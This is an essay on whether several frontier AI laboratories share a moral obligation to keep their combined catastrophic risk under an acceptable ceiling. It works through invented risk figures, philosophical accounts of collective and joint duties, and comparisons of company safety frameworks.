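# The Collective Obligation of AI Developers to Coordinate on Risk

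## Several laboratories, each adding a small risk

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. People in the field often call these companies laboratories or developers, and both words here mean the whole company, not just its research department. The laboratories make products that many people find useful, but they also accept that their systems could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by sabotaging the work of people who rely on them. "Catastrophe" here means a threat to human existence or a breakdown of the systems on which the whole world depends. This is the sense used in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's public rules for handling such dangers.

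Releasing any AI system means accepting some risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the hypothetical case of a company that releases a system and accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious person acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. Within the law, each laboratory decides for itself how much risk to accept, and nobody decides for all of them together. So each company's share of the risk could look acceptable even when the total does not. It is not obvious that the laboratories as a group can have an obligation to keep the total down, because they have no common board, vote or chief executive. Even if they do have one, it is a further question what any single company must do about it.

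### Five laboratories and a ceiling

The risk ceiling is the highest total probability of catastrophe that is morally acceptable over a given period. It cannot sensibly be zero, as the mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), because even crossing a street carries a minute chance of setting off events that end in global disaster, and nobody should stay indoors for that reason. How far above zero it should be is much harder to settle. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people equals 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström thinks that number must weigh heavily, but is unsure how far to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a figure of 2%. He does not think a smaller chance of extinction is reason enough to halt AI development, partly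 because AI might save humanity from other threats.

Suppose the ceiling is 2% over the next five years, and five laboratories each add a 0.8% chance of catastrophe over that time. These chances are independent, so if one laboratory's systems go wrong, another's are no more or less likely to. Each laboratory has also adopted a rule that its own contribution must stay below 1%, and all five follow it.

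Each laboratory has a 0.992 chance of getting through the five years without causing a catastrophe, so the chance that all five do is 0.992⁵, or about 0.961. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 3.9%, nearly twice the ceiling. The same calculation gives the total risk for other choices the companies might make.

| What the five laboratories do | Total chance of catastrophe | Under the 2% ceiling? |
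|---|---|---|
| All carry on at 0.8% | 3.9% | No |
| One stops, four carry on | 3.2% | No |
| Two stop, three carry on | 2.4% | No |
| Three stop, two carry on | 1.6% | Yes |
| Four cut to 0.4%, one carries on at 0.8% | 2.4% | No |
| All cut to 0.4% | just under 2% | Yes |

No laboratory can meet the ceiling alone. Even if one shut down, the total risk would fall by less than 0.8 percentage points, when it has to fall by nearly two. In *Collective Moral Obligations*, the philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher (2019) uses the term "joint necessity" for results that no one agent can produce. The necessity is strict if every available agent must help, and wide if only some of them must. Which kind applies to the five laboratories depends on what they are willing to do. If they are willing to stop, the necessity is wide, because any three can stop and the other two can carry on. If each will only halve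 its risk, the necessity is strict, because a single holdout would keep the total at 2.4%.

The 1% rule is part of the problem. Five companies each at that limit would create a total risk of 4.9%. To guarantee that the total stays within the ceiling, each company's limit would have to be about 0.4%, or about 0.2% if five more laboratories entered the business. Whether a company's limit is strict enough therefore depends on how many other companies there are and what they are doing, which the company cannot find out by examining its own systems.

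All these figures are invented, including the ceiling, since Aaronson's 2% is one person's judgement. Treating the risks as independent is also a simplification. If all five laboratories relied on the same flawed safety method, so that they failed together or not at all, the total would be only 0.8% and there would be no problem of this kind. If no two catastrophes could happen in the same five years, the total would be 4%. Assuming independence gives a result close to the top of that range. The example also treats each share as fixed, although competition may push a company into risks it would otherwise avoid, and the customers of a laboratory that stops may move to a less careful one.

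Some experts would probably consider these numbers low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI. Even when the experts imagined that companies and governments had taken all the cost-effective precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every kind of risk, and above 10% for five of them. Many established approaches to risk would treat 10% over five years as intolerable. The paper acknowledges that biases may have inflated the answers, and because it sorts risks by type rather than by company, its results can't show any one laboratory's share.

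### Keeping to the limit

If someone complained to one of the five companies about the 3.9% total, that company could truthfully reply that it had kept to its limit and could not have brought the total under the ceiling on its own. The other four could say the same, but the total would still be unacceptable.

Small risks can also add up over time. Häggström warns against using a figure like Aaronson's to approve AI systems one by one. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one OpenAI model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for each new model from Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek. Häggström reckons that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of survival falls below half at the 35th.

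Other dangerous industries express their risk limits as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits also apply per unit, so the total risk grows with the number of flights or plants. But in aviation a public regulator sets the figure for every company, and could tighten it if traffic grew.

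AI has nothing comparable, and even the 1% rule is more definite than what real companies seem to have adopted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from other high-risk industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. Many of their thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which require certain safeguards once a system can do a certain dangerous thing. These differ from one company to the next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules on cyberattacks and found that Google DeepMind's threshold depended on the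 extra harm expected, OpenAI's depended on what the model could do, and Anthropic no longer had one. Nobody could add these thresholds up to a total risk and compare it with a ceiling.

Some companies go further and measure their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what competitors have already released. This is somewhat reasonable, since a system that gives a criminal nothing new may do little extra harm. But if every company considers only its own addition, the total risk can keep rising even when each addition is small. Stelling and colleagues note that the practice could let standards weaken across the whole industry, and Ziosi and colleagues list the industry-wide build-up of risk as an unsolved problem.

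The laboratories accept the example's premise that the total risk depends on several companies at once. Anthropic used to promise that it would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. It now keeps one list of what it plans to do in any case and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to carrying out the second list on its own. Its reason is that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Google DeepMind, in a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, expects its own precautions to protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The companies' statements do not settle what follows morally from this premise.

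### Obligation and blame

The two replies may be a good defence against some charges, depending on whether the charge is about blame or obligation.

Blame concerns what an agent did or failed to do, and whether the agent could have known and acted better. An obligation, or duty, is forward-looking and concerns what an agent morally must do. Toni Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, illustrates the difference with remarks by two secretaries-general of the United Nations. Ban Ki-moon assigned a duty when he said that the international community had a responsibility to stop the killing in Syria. Kofi Annan assigned blame when he said that the international community was guilty of sins of omission over the genocide in Rwanda. The word "responsibility" covers both, so it is worth avoiding where the difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's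 *Collective Responsibility* (2005) says that forward-looking responsibility concerns what an agent can be expected to do to remedy a harm or prevent it from happening again, and has nothing to do with blame in general.

In the example, an obligation to limit the total risk is different from blame for a catastrophe. With a total risk of 3.9%, by far the most likely outcome is that the five years pass without a catastrophe, so there would be none to blame anyone for. But if the laboratories had an obligation to bring the total under 2%, they had it from the first day, even if no catastrophe followed. If a catastrophe did happen, it would most likely come from one laboratory, and people would look there for someone to blame, although the obligation to keep the total down would have applied to all five.

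"We kept to our limit" is a fair answer to someone who accuses a company of breaking its rule, but it doesn't show that 1% was the right limit in a world with five laboratories. "We could not have fixed the total" may well show that no company had a duty to fix it alone, but a company could still have had a duty to approach the other four.

### Who could have the obligation

An obligation must belong to an agent, but the agent need not be a human being. In *Group Responsibility*, Christian List (2019) defines a group agent as an organized collective that pursues goals in its own right. It has something that works as beliefs and something that works as goals, and it can act on those goals in light of those beliefs. Firms, courts, universities and states can qualify. To be fit to bear responsibility, a group agent must also be able to make moral judgements about its choices and be guided by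 them, have access to the relevant information, and have control over what it does.

List illustrates why this matters with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ship. But nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster, because the law assigned responsibility to individuals and the fault was spread across the organization. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. If the ferry company was itself an agent, the company could be held responsible.

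A laboratory is a group agent in this sense, because it has a board and executives, adopts policies that some of its staff oppose, and carries them out. The five laboratories together are an unorganized group, not a group agent, because they have no common procedure for making decisions and acting on them. The philosopher Peter French drew a similar distinction between conglomerates and aggregates, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains partly by what happens when members change. A company is still the same company after its whole staff has turned over, whereas replacing one of the five laboratories with another firm would make a different set of five. List's solution to the responsibility gap is not available at this level, because the five do not belong to a larger company.

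Most philosophical writing on unorganized groups is about people who happen to be in the same place, like pedestrians on a pavement. The laboratories are unusual because each is itself an organization, with lawyers, planners and plenty of time to think. The nearest parallel is probably Erskine's "coalition of the willing", a set of states that join forces for one military intervention without any formal body over them. She judges that such a coalition cannot bear duties, mainly because it has no procedure that could commit all its members to a decision. The case for the five laboratories bearing duties as a group is weaker still, since a coalition has at least declared a common purpose. But if only single agents can have duties, and no single agent can do what the situation demands, then nobody has a duty to do it, a conclusion Erskine finds "eminently unsatisfactory".

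Philosophers have given three answers about who has the obligation. The first is that the group has it, whether or not it is organized. Virginia Held raised this possibility in 1970 with the case of strangers who share a train, and *Distributing Collective Obligation* defends a version in which a group can have an obligation if its members ought to be ready to play their parts and their readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act. The second is that the laboratories have one obligation jointly, with no further entity that has it. Schwenkenbecher's *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* describes duties of this kind, which are neither the duties of a group agent nor a set of separate personal duties. The third, which Schwenkenbecher associates with Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith, is that only the individual laboratories have obligations. On that view, "the laboratories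 must keep the total under 2%" is a loose way of describing five separate duties, each to work towards a result that no company can deliver alone.

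## The view that the group itself has the obligation

Most arguments that unorganized groups can have obligations start with people who could have helped someone and did not. Virginia Held's "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970) describes strangers in a subway car who watch one person attack another and do nothing. In Hans Bernhard Schmid's version, from "Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections" (2016), the attacker is too strong for any single passenger, but two passengers could stop the attack with very little organization.

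In this version, nobody has a duty to step in alone, because that would be dangerous and would probably fail. So if everyone stays seated, it seems unfair to blame any one passenger for not stopping the attack. Held thought the passengers as a group were still responsible for failing to act, even though they were strangers with no agreed way of making decisions.

This claim about blame implies a claim about obligation, because nobody can fairly blame a group for failing to stop an attack unless the group ought to have stopped it.

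### Held's two conclusions

As Michael Doan explains in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, Held's first conclusion applies to a group of strangers only when the right action is "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome is clearly good. Both conditions hold on the subway, where any sensible passenger can see that two or three people should stop the attacker.

Held's second conclusion covers cases where something clearly has to be done but it is unclear what. A group can then be responsible for not becoming one that can decide. In one of Held's examples, several people find an injured man whom none of them can rescue alone, and he bleeds to death while they argue about how to help. Perhaps no method was obviously right, but they could have let one person choose. Held thought that people who are sure a political system must change, but not sure how, might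 likewise be responsible for never having become a group that could decide.

Under the first conclusion, the five laboratories would be obligated to bring the total risk under 2%. Under the second, they would be obligated to set up some way of deciding together what to do about that risk.

Larry May (1990) extended Held's idea to "loosely structured" groups, using the case of bystanders who let a child drown. This label suits the laboratories better than "random collection", because they know who the others are and some of their published safety rules cover what the rest of the industry should do. May also called such groups "putative", since the members could become a collective agent but have not yet.

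David Copp objected that a group cannot be responsible for failing to act unless it has the features that collective action requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May had described two such features a few years earlier. The members' relationships must enable each of them to do things they could not do alone, and some members must have the authority to present their actions as the group's. Nobody has the authority to act for all five laboratories. Held and May can reply that the group's wrong may have been failing to give someone that authority when it could have. I think this reply is fair when the members had time and a way to talk to each other, as the laboratories do, but much weaker when they had neither.

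### Bystanders and companies that cause the risk

Doan points out that in the standard examples, the victims are helpless and the bystanders had no part in causing the trouble. A single joint action would be certain to solve the problem and would require little sacrifice. None of this is true of the laboratories. They create the risk themselves, there are several ways to reduce it, each could require them to give up a great deal, and a new competitor could undo the result.

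The laboratories create the risk, which mostly strengthens the case against them. A train passenger can reasonably ask why stopping a stranger's attack should fall to whoever happened to be aboard. A laboratory can't raise this objection about a danger that comes from its own products. It also doesn't need strength or courage to help, because it can lower the total risk by doing less of what it already does.

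But the same fact raises doubt about whether the group needs an obligation at all. Each company already has an ordinary duty not to endanger people. If adding a 0.8% chance of catastrophe is wrong in itself, each company must stop, whatever the other four do. A group obligation adds something only if each company's share of the risk is acceptable by itself but the total is not. The rest of the argument therefore has to assume that a 0.8% risk would be acceptable if only one company were developing AI, which many people would dispute.

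### Petersson's girder

Björn Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, agrees with Held that a group without a decision procedure can sometimes deserve blame, but thinks that Held, May and Torbjörn Tännsjö apply the idea too widely. Petersson imagines someone who dies trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Every pair of people who didn't lift the girder has the same causal connection to the death, including pairs who had never heard of the accident, and it would be absurd to blame them all.

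Tännsjö compared the responsibility of groups to strict liability, the legal rule under which a manufacturer may have to pay for damage from an unsafe product even if it was not at fault. Petersson replies that strict liability exists mainly to compensate victims and prevent harm, so the comparison can show that penalties on a group would be useful, but not that the group deserves them.

Tännsjö also suggested that any set of people can count as an agent whose attitudes are the sum of its members' attitudes. Petersson thinks this fails because the members' attitudes don't determine what the group decides. Suppose three of the five laboratories want a common limit on risk and two oppose it. The group would adopt the limit under majority rule but not under a unanimity rule, and without any rule its decision is undetermined.

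Petersson's own condition is that the members must have thought about what they could do as a group, and that these thoughts must help to explain what they did. Three versions of the girder story show how it works:

- Two people know about the accident but cannot communicate, so they have no way to coordinate. Neither they nor the pair deserves blame.
- They could communicate, but one or both refuse to consider what they could do together. Whoever refused is individually to blame.
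- Both consider it and agree to lift, but they cannot agree whether to pull on "three" or on "ten", and the victim dies while they argue. Here the pair itself may be to blame.

The laboratories can communicate, so the first version does not apply to them. A company that kept to its 1% limit and never asked what the five could do together would be like the person who refuses to think about joint action. If all five discussed their total risk but could not agree whether three should stop or all should halve their risk, they would be closer to the pair who argue about the count. Anthropic's separate list of what the whole industry should do suggests that at least one real laboratory has considered the group's options.

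Petersson's condition is about who deserves blame, and it is much more plausible there than as a condition on obligations. If it applied to obligations, the five could avoid having one as a group by never thinking of themselves as a group, which would be odd. It makes sense to criticize a company for ignoring the group's options only if those options mattered morally before the company considered them. Someone who believes in group obligations can say that the options mattered because the group already ought to have been doing something.

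### An obligation-bearer of last resort

Bill Wringe defends group obligations without starting from blame. Wringe (2014), in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*, starts from an objection to the idea that people have a right to food and other basic necessities. Critics say that such a right would require someone to have an obligation to provide these things, and that sometimes there is nobody who could plausibly have it. Wringe keeps the right and concludes that there must be someone after all. The argument has five steps:

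1. Everyone has a right to have certain basic needs met.
2. A right of this kind exists only if someone has an obligation to see to those needs.
3. For some people, no individual and no obvious organization can plausibly have that obligation. Wringe's example is a starving person in a drought-stricken part of a failed state, where the neighbours are starving too and the government can do nothing.
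4. Such people still have the right. Otherwise rights would give out just when people most needed them.
5. The obligation must therefore belong to something else, and the best candidate is everyone now alive.

Wringe calls humanity as a whole the "obligation-bearer of last resort". Humanity has billions of members and no common decision procedure. If it can still have an obligation, a lack of organization is no reason to think that five companies cannot have one. Many philosophers object that only agents can have obligations. Wringe replies that a group can have an obligation as long as some agents, usually its members, are answerable for whether the group meets it.

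Applying the argument to AI requires replacing the right to basic necessities with a right against danger, such as a right not to face more than a 2% chance of catastrophe from AI over five years. This right is easier to defend in one way, because people disagree about whether strangers owe each other food, but few deny that strangers owe it to each other not to put their lives at risk. It is harder to defend in another way, because it limits the combined risk from all laboratories. Each laboratory could say that people have rights against it in particular, and that it has respected them by adding only 0.8 percentage points to the total.

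The best answer to this is probably to imagine that one company ran all five research programmes. It would create a 3.9% risk, which is clearly over the ceiling. If the company then split into five independent firms that carried on as before, everyone else would be in just as much danger. It would be strange if they lost their complaint because of a change in ownership. This supports the fourth step, that the right survives even when it's hard to say who has the matching obligation.

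The third step changes most. A starving person in a failed state has no working institution to turn to, but the laboratories operate in countries with governments that could regulate them. If a government could keep the total down but chooses not to, the obligation may stay with that government, and no bearer of last resort is needed. The step is more convincing when the laboratories are spread over several countries, because one government may be unable to control the total alone.

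Even then, the argument leads to an obligation held by everyone alive, not by five companies. Assigning it to the companies requires a further premise, such as that those who create a danger should be the first to reduce it. That premise is plausible, but it comes from ordinary ideas about causing harm, not from Wringe's argument about unmet needs.

### From the group's duty to each member's

An obligation of the group would be of little use if it had no consequences for the members. Wringe proposes that if a group ought to do something, and a certain set of actions by its members would amount to doing it, then each member has a pro tanto duty to do its part in that set. Such a duty has real weight but can give way to something more important. Wringe defends this principle with Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act as if they were making laws for a community in which everyone treats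 everyone else as mattering in their own right. Such a lawmaker would want all obligations met, including those of groups. Because groups can act only through their members, the lawmaker would also want the members to do their parts.

The five laboratories in the example could get under the ceiling in several ways. Any three could stop, and each laboratory belongs to six of the ten possible groups of three. Or each of the five could cut its risk to 0.4%. Wringe's principle therefore gives each laboratory a duty to stop and also a duty to carry on at half the risk, but a laboratory cannot do both.

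Wringe accepts that pro tanto duties can conflict in this way, because some will be stronger than others. The duty to follow one plan may be stronger because that plan is less demanding, stands out more clearly or shares the burden more fairly, or because the group chose it by a good procedure. Halving everyone's risk looks fairer than closing three companies, though it leaves no margin if one company cheats. The laboratories have no procedure for choosing between the two plans, which is one reason Wringe thinks members of such groups have a duty to promote forms of organization that would let the group meet its obligation.

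In *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, Violetta Igneski (2020) gives two conditions for a group to have a duty of this kind. There must be evidence that the group can prevent a harm or wrong, and the members must know this or be in a position where they should know it. If both conditions are met, they have a duty as a group to prevent it, even if the group is not an agent, or not yet one.

The five laboratories meet the first condition in the example, since they could all stop tomorrow. In the real world their capacity is less secure. If they held back and five new companies took their place, the original five could no longer keep the total down.

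The second condition is harder to judge. The companies know that the total risk depends on all of them, but they don't know how large it is, because their safety policies don't give figures that anyone could add up. Igneski's condition covers what members should know as well as what they do know. If the companies could get a rough figure by sharing their own estimates, ignorance is a poor excuse. If nobody can estimate such risks at all, ignorance is a better excuse, but it would then be odd for any company to feel sure that its own share was small.

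Igneski also thinks the group's duty explains why its members have theirs. On this view, a laboratory should spend time and money on approaching its competitors because the five together ought to keep the total down, and an approach is part of how they could do it. Wringe makes a similar point against Stephanie Collins, who accepts that individuals can have duties to organize but, in Wringe's reading, treats this as a basic moral fact with no further explanation.

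This is a real advantage in rescue cases, where the passengers have no other connection to the victim. It is smaller for the AI companies. A company might have to approach the others simply because its own products endanger people and it can't make them safe enough alone. That reason involves the other companies but doesn't depend on an obligation held by all five as a group.

The group view seems to explain better what happens when only some members have to act. Igneski (2017), in *The Human Right to Subsistence and the Collective Duty to Aid*, considers four bystanders at an emergency where three are enough to carry out the rescue. The fourth still has to stay willing to help in case the others need it. Likewise, if three laboratories stopped, the other two could carry on, but they would have to be ready to cut back if one of the three started again.

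### Blame that does not divide

Another argument for the group view is that some failures leave blame which nobody can share out among the members. It goes roughly like this:

1. A group failed to do something that it should have done, and blame for this is appropriate.
2. No member deserves blame for that failure, because no member could have been expected to do the thing alone.
3. Blaming the members for not getting organized is blame for a different failure.
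4. So the blame belongs to the group, and the group must have had the obligation.

Held, by contrast, thought that if a random collection is responsible for a failure, every member is responsible too, perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid objects with the example of a passenger who calls the police and asks the others for help, but they all look away. The group has still failed to stop the attack, yet this passenger has done nothing wrong. Blaming a smaller group that excludes the passenger doesn't solve the problem, because the others should have acted together with the passenger.

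In a seminar with the same title, Schmid (2017) adds that blaming each person for not mobilizing the others accounts for the failure to organize, but not for the failure to stop the attack, which is what mattered to the victim.

Sara Chant gives a more extreme case, which Schmid also discusses. Three people hold each other at gunpoint, and whoever lowers a gun puts everyone in danger. A child nearby is dying of thirst, and they could save the child only if each gave up their last sip of water. Chant argues that none of them is to blame for keeping hold of their gun, but that together they are responsible for the child's death.

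Laboratories in a race may see their situation this way. Each may believe that if it stopped, less careful competitors would take its customers and the world would be no safer. But the laboratories have years to talk, not seconds, and each could offer to hold back if the others did. They also started the race themselves. That makes it much harder to believe that no one is to blame for anything here than in the case of the three people with guns.

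Schmid accepts that when one person refuses to help, the blame for the group's failure passes to that person. This weakens the argument as applied to AI companies, because it would often be possible to find out which of them had refused to cooperate. A catastrophe would also probably be caused by a single company, and the blame would then fall on that company.

The argument works better for the excess risk itself. The total of 3.9% is 1.9 percentage points over the ceiling, but the excess can't be attributed to any particular laboratory, because all five contributed the same 0.8% and any two of them alone would have been within the limit. If the excess was wrong and no laboratory's share was, this suggests that the five did wrong together. Someone who rejects group obligations could reply that the excess was bad without being anyone's wrongdoing, and that the only wrongs were the separate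 failures to cooperate.

On Schmid's own account, a failure is "ours" when the members are aware of it, or should be, as something they are doing together. He imagines train passengers who see their own car reflected in the window and mistake it for the next train. They are outraged that the people there are ignoring an attack. They know that a group is doing wrong, but not that they are the group. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it complained about the risks the industry was taking as though it were not part of the industry.

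### What is obvious about AI

Held's first conclusion applies only when the right action is obvious, and for AI it is not. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk there is, how much is acceptable, and whether AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Even in the example, where the numbers are given, there is more than one way to get under the ceiling.

Doan thinks this requirement excuses too much. He describes four friends who contribute to climate change through ordinary activities such as heating their apartments and driving. When someone complains to a police officer that the four are doing nothing, the officer asks what exactly they are failing to do, and says to come back with a clear solution. Doan argues that if groups had obligations only when a solution was already clear, they would never have an obligation to work one out. He would rather start from how people solve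 unfamiliar problems together, as volunteers in New Orleans did when they set up clinics and supply centres after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when official help had failed.

This objection is strong against the first conclusion but weaker against the second, which allows for problems without a clear solution. The laboratories can have an obligation to create some way of deciding even if they have not agreed on a ceiling or on who should cut back. So Held's second conclusion fits AI much better.

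This view still requires it to be obvious that something has to be done, and not everyone would accept even that. Someone who thinks the total risk is tiny may see no need for the laboratories to organize. But no single laboratory can check the total risk by itself, so the case for a shared way of estimating it is stronger than the case for any particular limit. A company could accept a shared method while expecting the estimate to be low.

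An obligation to organize also protects everyone else less than an obligation to keep the risk down. The laboratories could set up a joint body and give it good information, and it could still approve a total risk of 3.9%. They could also talk for five years without deciding anything, and would then have done little better than the people who argued while the injured man bled to death.

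## The view that the laboratories share one obligation jointly

If the obligation belongs to the five laboratories as a group, then it belongs to something that cannot think or act for itself, which many philosophers find hard to accept. A joint obligation avoids this problem because the laboratories hold it together, and no further entity is involved.

Schwenkenbecher, in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, thinks that people can hold an obligation jointly, much as two people play a duet. Neither can play it alone, and there is no third musician who plays it for them. The obligation itself is an ordinary one, such as a duty to help someone in danger.

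In one of Schwenkenbecher's examples, it takes two people to lift a heavy table. Three are available, but a third lifter would get in the way. They can't all have a duty to lift it, and it would be arbitrary to say which two do. Her solution is that all three have an obligation to make sure that two of them lift the table and the other keeps clear. They can work out who does what by talking, or just by watching each other.

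The joint view helps with a difficulty in Wringe's version of the group view, which gave each laboratory both a duty to stop and a duty to carry on at half the risk. On the joint view, the five laboratories have a single obligation to bring the total risk under 2%. Until they have chosen a plan, no laboratory has a duty to stop or to halve its risk, but each has a duty to help choose the plan.

### Conditions for a joint duty

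*Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014) describes a real accident in which eight passers-by lifted a burning car off a motorcyclist. Schwenkenbecher accepts that only agents can have duties, and that no agent has a duty to do what it cannot do. But no passer-by could lift the car alone, so if each person's duties depend only on what that person can do alone, nobody had a duty to free the motorcyclist.

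Schwenkenbecher thinks, like Schmid, that blaming each person only for not helping would leave out the most serious wrong, the failure to save the victim. She therefore applies the requirement of ability to agents jointly, so if several agents ought to do something together, they must be able to do it together. The passers-by were able to lift the car together, and each of them is an agent, so they could hold the duty. Her wording covers organizations as well as people, so it can apply to companies.

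According to the 2014 paper, strangers have a joint duty only under fairly narrow conditions, and being able to do something good together is not enough. The laboratories meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | The five laboratories in the example | Real laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A definite goal | Yes, a total under 2% | No agreed ceiling |
| A definite group | Yes | Roughly, but new companies can enter |
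| Members can communicate and combine their actions | Yes | Yes, though competitors keep secrets |
| It is clear what each must do | Not yet, because several plans would work | No |
| No member has to make a disproportionate sacrifice | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan |

By these standards, real laboratories probably don't yet have a joint duty to meet a ceiling. Schwenkenbecher expects such duties to be rare and thinks complex tasks often need an organized group. But her conditions are for duties to help people, and she leaves open whether large groups can have duties not to cause harm. The laboratories produce the risk themselves, so not knowing the best way to reduce it is a weaker excuse for them than not knowing how to lift a car is for a passer-by.

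She also thinks each member should first find out whether they share a joint duty. If they do not, each should try to create the conditions for one or help in some other way, whichever looks more promising. This comes close to Held's idea that a group can be responsible for never having organized itself, except that here each laboratory has the duty to start organizing.

The condition about sacrifice matters because some plans require a far greater sacrifice from one company than from another. Schwenkenbecher weighs each member's sacrifice against the benefit separately. Halving risk might delay a laboratory's products, while stopping might destroy the company. If stopping were too much to ask of one laboratory, the five could still have a joint duty as long as three others could stop instead.

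If a plan needs only three of the five laboratories to stop, each might assume that it is one of the two that can carry on. Schwenkenbecher rules this out by requiring each member to count itself among those needed unless it has good reason to think that enough others are already acting, or that too few ever will. If all five carried on, each waiting for three others to stop, none could excuse itself by claiming to be one of the two.

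### Asking what "we" should do

In later work, Schwenkenbecher says more about how members should think. Suppose the plan is for all five laboratories to halve their risk. A laboratory that considers only its own options might reason like this:

1. If the other four halve their risk, my cut will bring the total under 2%, so I ought to make it.
2. If even one of them does not, the total will stay over 2% unless I do far more than my share.
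3. I do not know what they will do, so I have no definite duty to cut.

If all five laboratories reason this way, nothing changes. Schwenkenbecher points out that each may be waiting for the others to act. Or each may continue as before, which releases the others from any duty that depended on its cooperation.

Her alternative is "we-reasoning", which starts from what the members could achieve together:

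1. The five of us can get the total under 2%, or carry on at 3.9%, or make cuts that are too small. Getting under 2% is best.
2. We can do that if each of us halves its risk.
3. So I ought to do my part in bringing this about, for instance by telling the other four that I am willing and asking whether they are.

Staff at an AI company already say "we" to mean the company. If the laboratories share one obligation, "we" has to include the company's competitors, which may be the hardest part of the view to put into practice.

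Schwenkenbecher takes the idea from a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose A or B without talking. If both choose A they win a large prize, if both choose B they win a small one, and if they choose differently they get nothing. A player who looks only for the best response to the other's choice can work out that she should match it, but not whether to choose A or B. Yet most people choose A at once. The economist Michael Bacharach explained this by proposing that they ask what "we" should do and then do their part.

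The game is kinder than the AI business, because both players want the same result. A laboratory may gain customers by carrying on while the others cut back. We-reasoning can tell it what it ought to do, but doesn't take away that temptation. Schwenkenbecher cites experiments in which people seem to reason this way, but knows of none that looked at moral decisions, and a company with investors might behave quite differently.

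If only one of the five laboratories halved its risk, the total would fall from about 3.9% to about 3.5%. That is still well over the ceiling, but the reduction gives the laboratory a reason to cut its risk even if it never considers what the five can do together. This reason would be weaker, or might disappear, if the laboratory's customers moved to a less careful company.

If the laboratories share one obligation, each has to decide how much to do before it knows whether the others will join in. Schwenkenbecher imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a red button. If both press, they free someone trapped under a log. She thinks each ought to press without knowing what the other will do. This is plausible, but pressing a button requires no sacrifice. A laboratory that halves the risk it creates without knowing what the others will do could lose a great deal for a small reduction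 in the overall danger.

Her own account allows for this difference. She draws on Christopher Woodard's view that a good pattern of group action gives each member some reason to do its part even if the others are unwilling, but that their unwillingness can weaken this reason. A laboratory with an unwilling rival may therefore have some reason to cut, but not enough to outweigh what it would lose. It can test the rival's willingness by asking, and would lose much less that way than by cutting.

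### When the laboratories disagree

On Schwenkenbecher's later account, people have a joint obligation if each of them, thinking conscientiously, would have reason to judge a joint option best and to work out a part in it. They must also be able to carry it out together without undue burden, and have no weightier duty that conflicts with it. The obligation depends on the evidence they could obtain, not on which option would in fact turn out best. In *Getting Our Act Together*, Schwenkenbecher warns against assuming that a group has an obligation whenever it could produce a good result.

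This makes disagreement a serious problem. Schwenkenbecher thinks a joint obligation can lapse if members reasonably disagree about which joint option is best and so cannot settle on one. One laboratory might believe that the world is safest if the most careful company stays in the lead, and that it is the most careful. If this belief is reasonable, the five may have no joint obligation to meet the ceiling.

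Such a belief would also be convenient for the company that held it. Schwenkenbecher replies that members have to look for evidence and should give it to others who need it. A laboratory could not escape the obligation by refusing to look at its competitors' risk estimates. Another laboratory could even create a joint obligation by showing it the estimates and offering to cooperate.

Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations*, also loosens the requirement of agreement. It can be enough that conscientious thought would lead a sufficiently large subset of the members to the same conclusion. In the example, three laboratories prepared to stop would be enough, so one eccentric opinion would not cancel the obligation.

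According to Blomberg and Petersson's *Team Reasoning and Collective Moral Obligation* (2023), several agents can have an obligation together only if each can see their situation from the group's point of view and has at least a general capacity to deliberate about what they ought to do together. The laboratories could probably do both, since they employ people to think about industry-wide risk. But on this account, an obligation held together doesn't imply that any member has an obligation to contribute, so a laboratory would need some further principle to work out what it should do itself.

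### Björnsson's polluted lake

On Gunnar Björnsson's account, whether people share an obligation depends on what would happen if they cared enough. In *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014), he imagines that Alice, Bertha and Claudia live around a lake and learn that the solvent they use on their boats is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of the three stop polluting. Alice cannot save the fish if the other two keep polluting, and the fish will survive whatever she does if the other two stop. Either way, it is hard to say that Alice has an obligation to save them, yet the three together seem to have one.

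The laboratories are in a very similar position, except that three out of five need to stop instead of two out of three. Like the boat owners, they cause the danger themselves.

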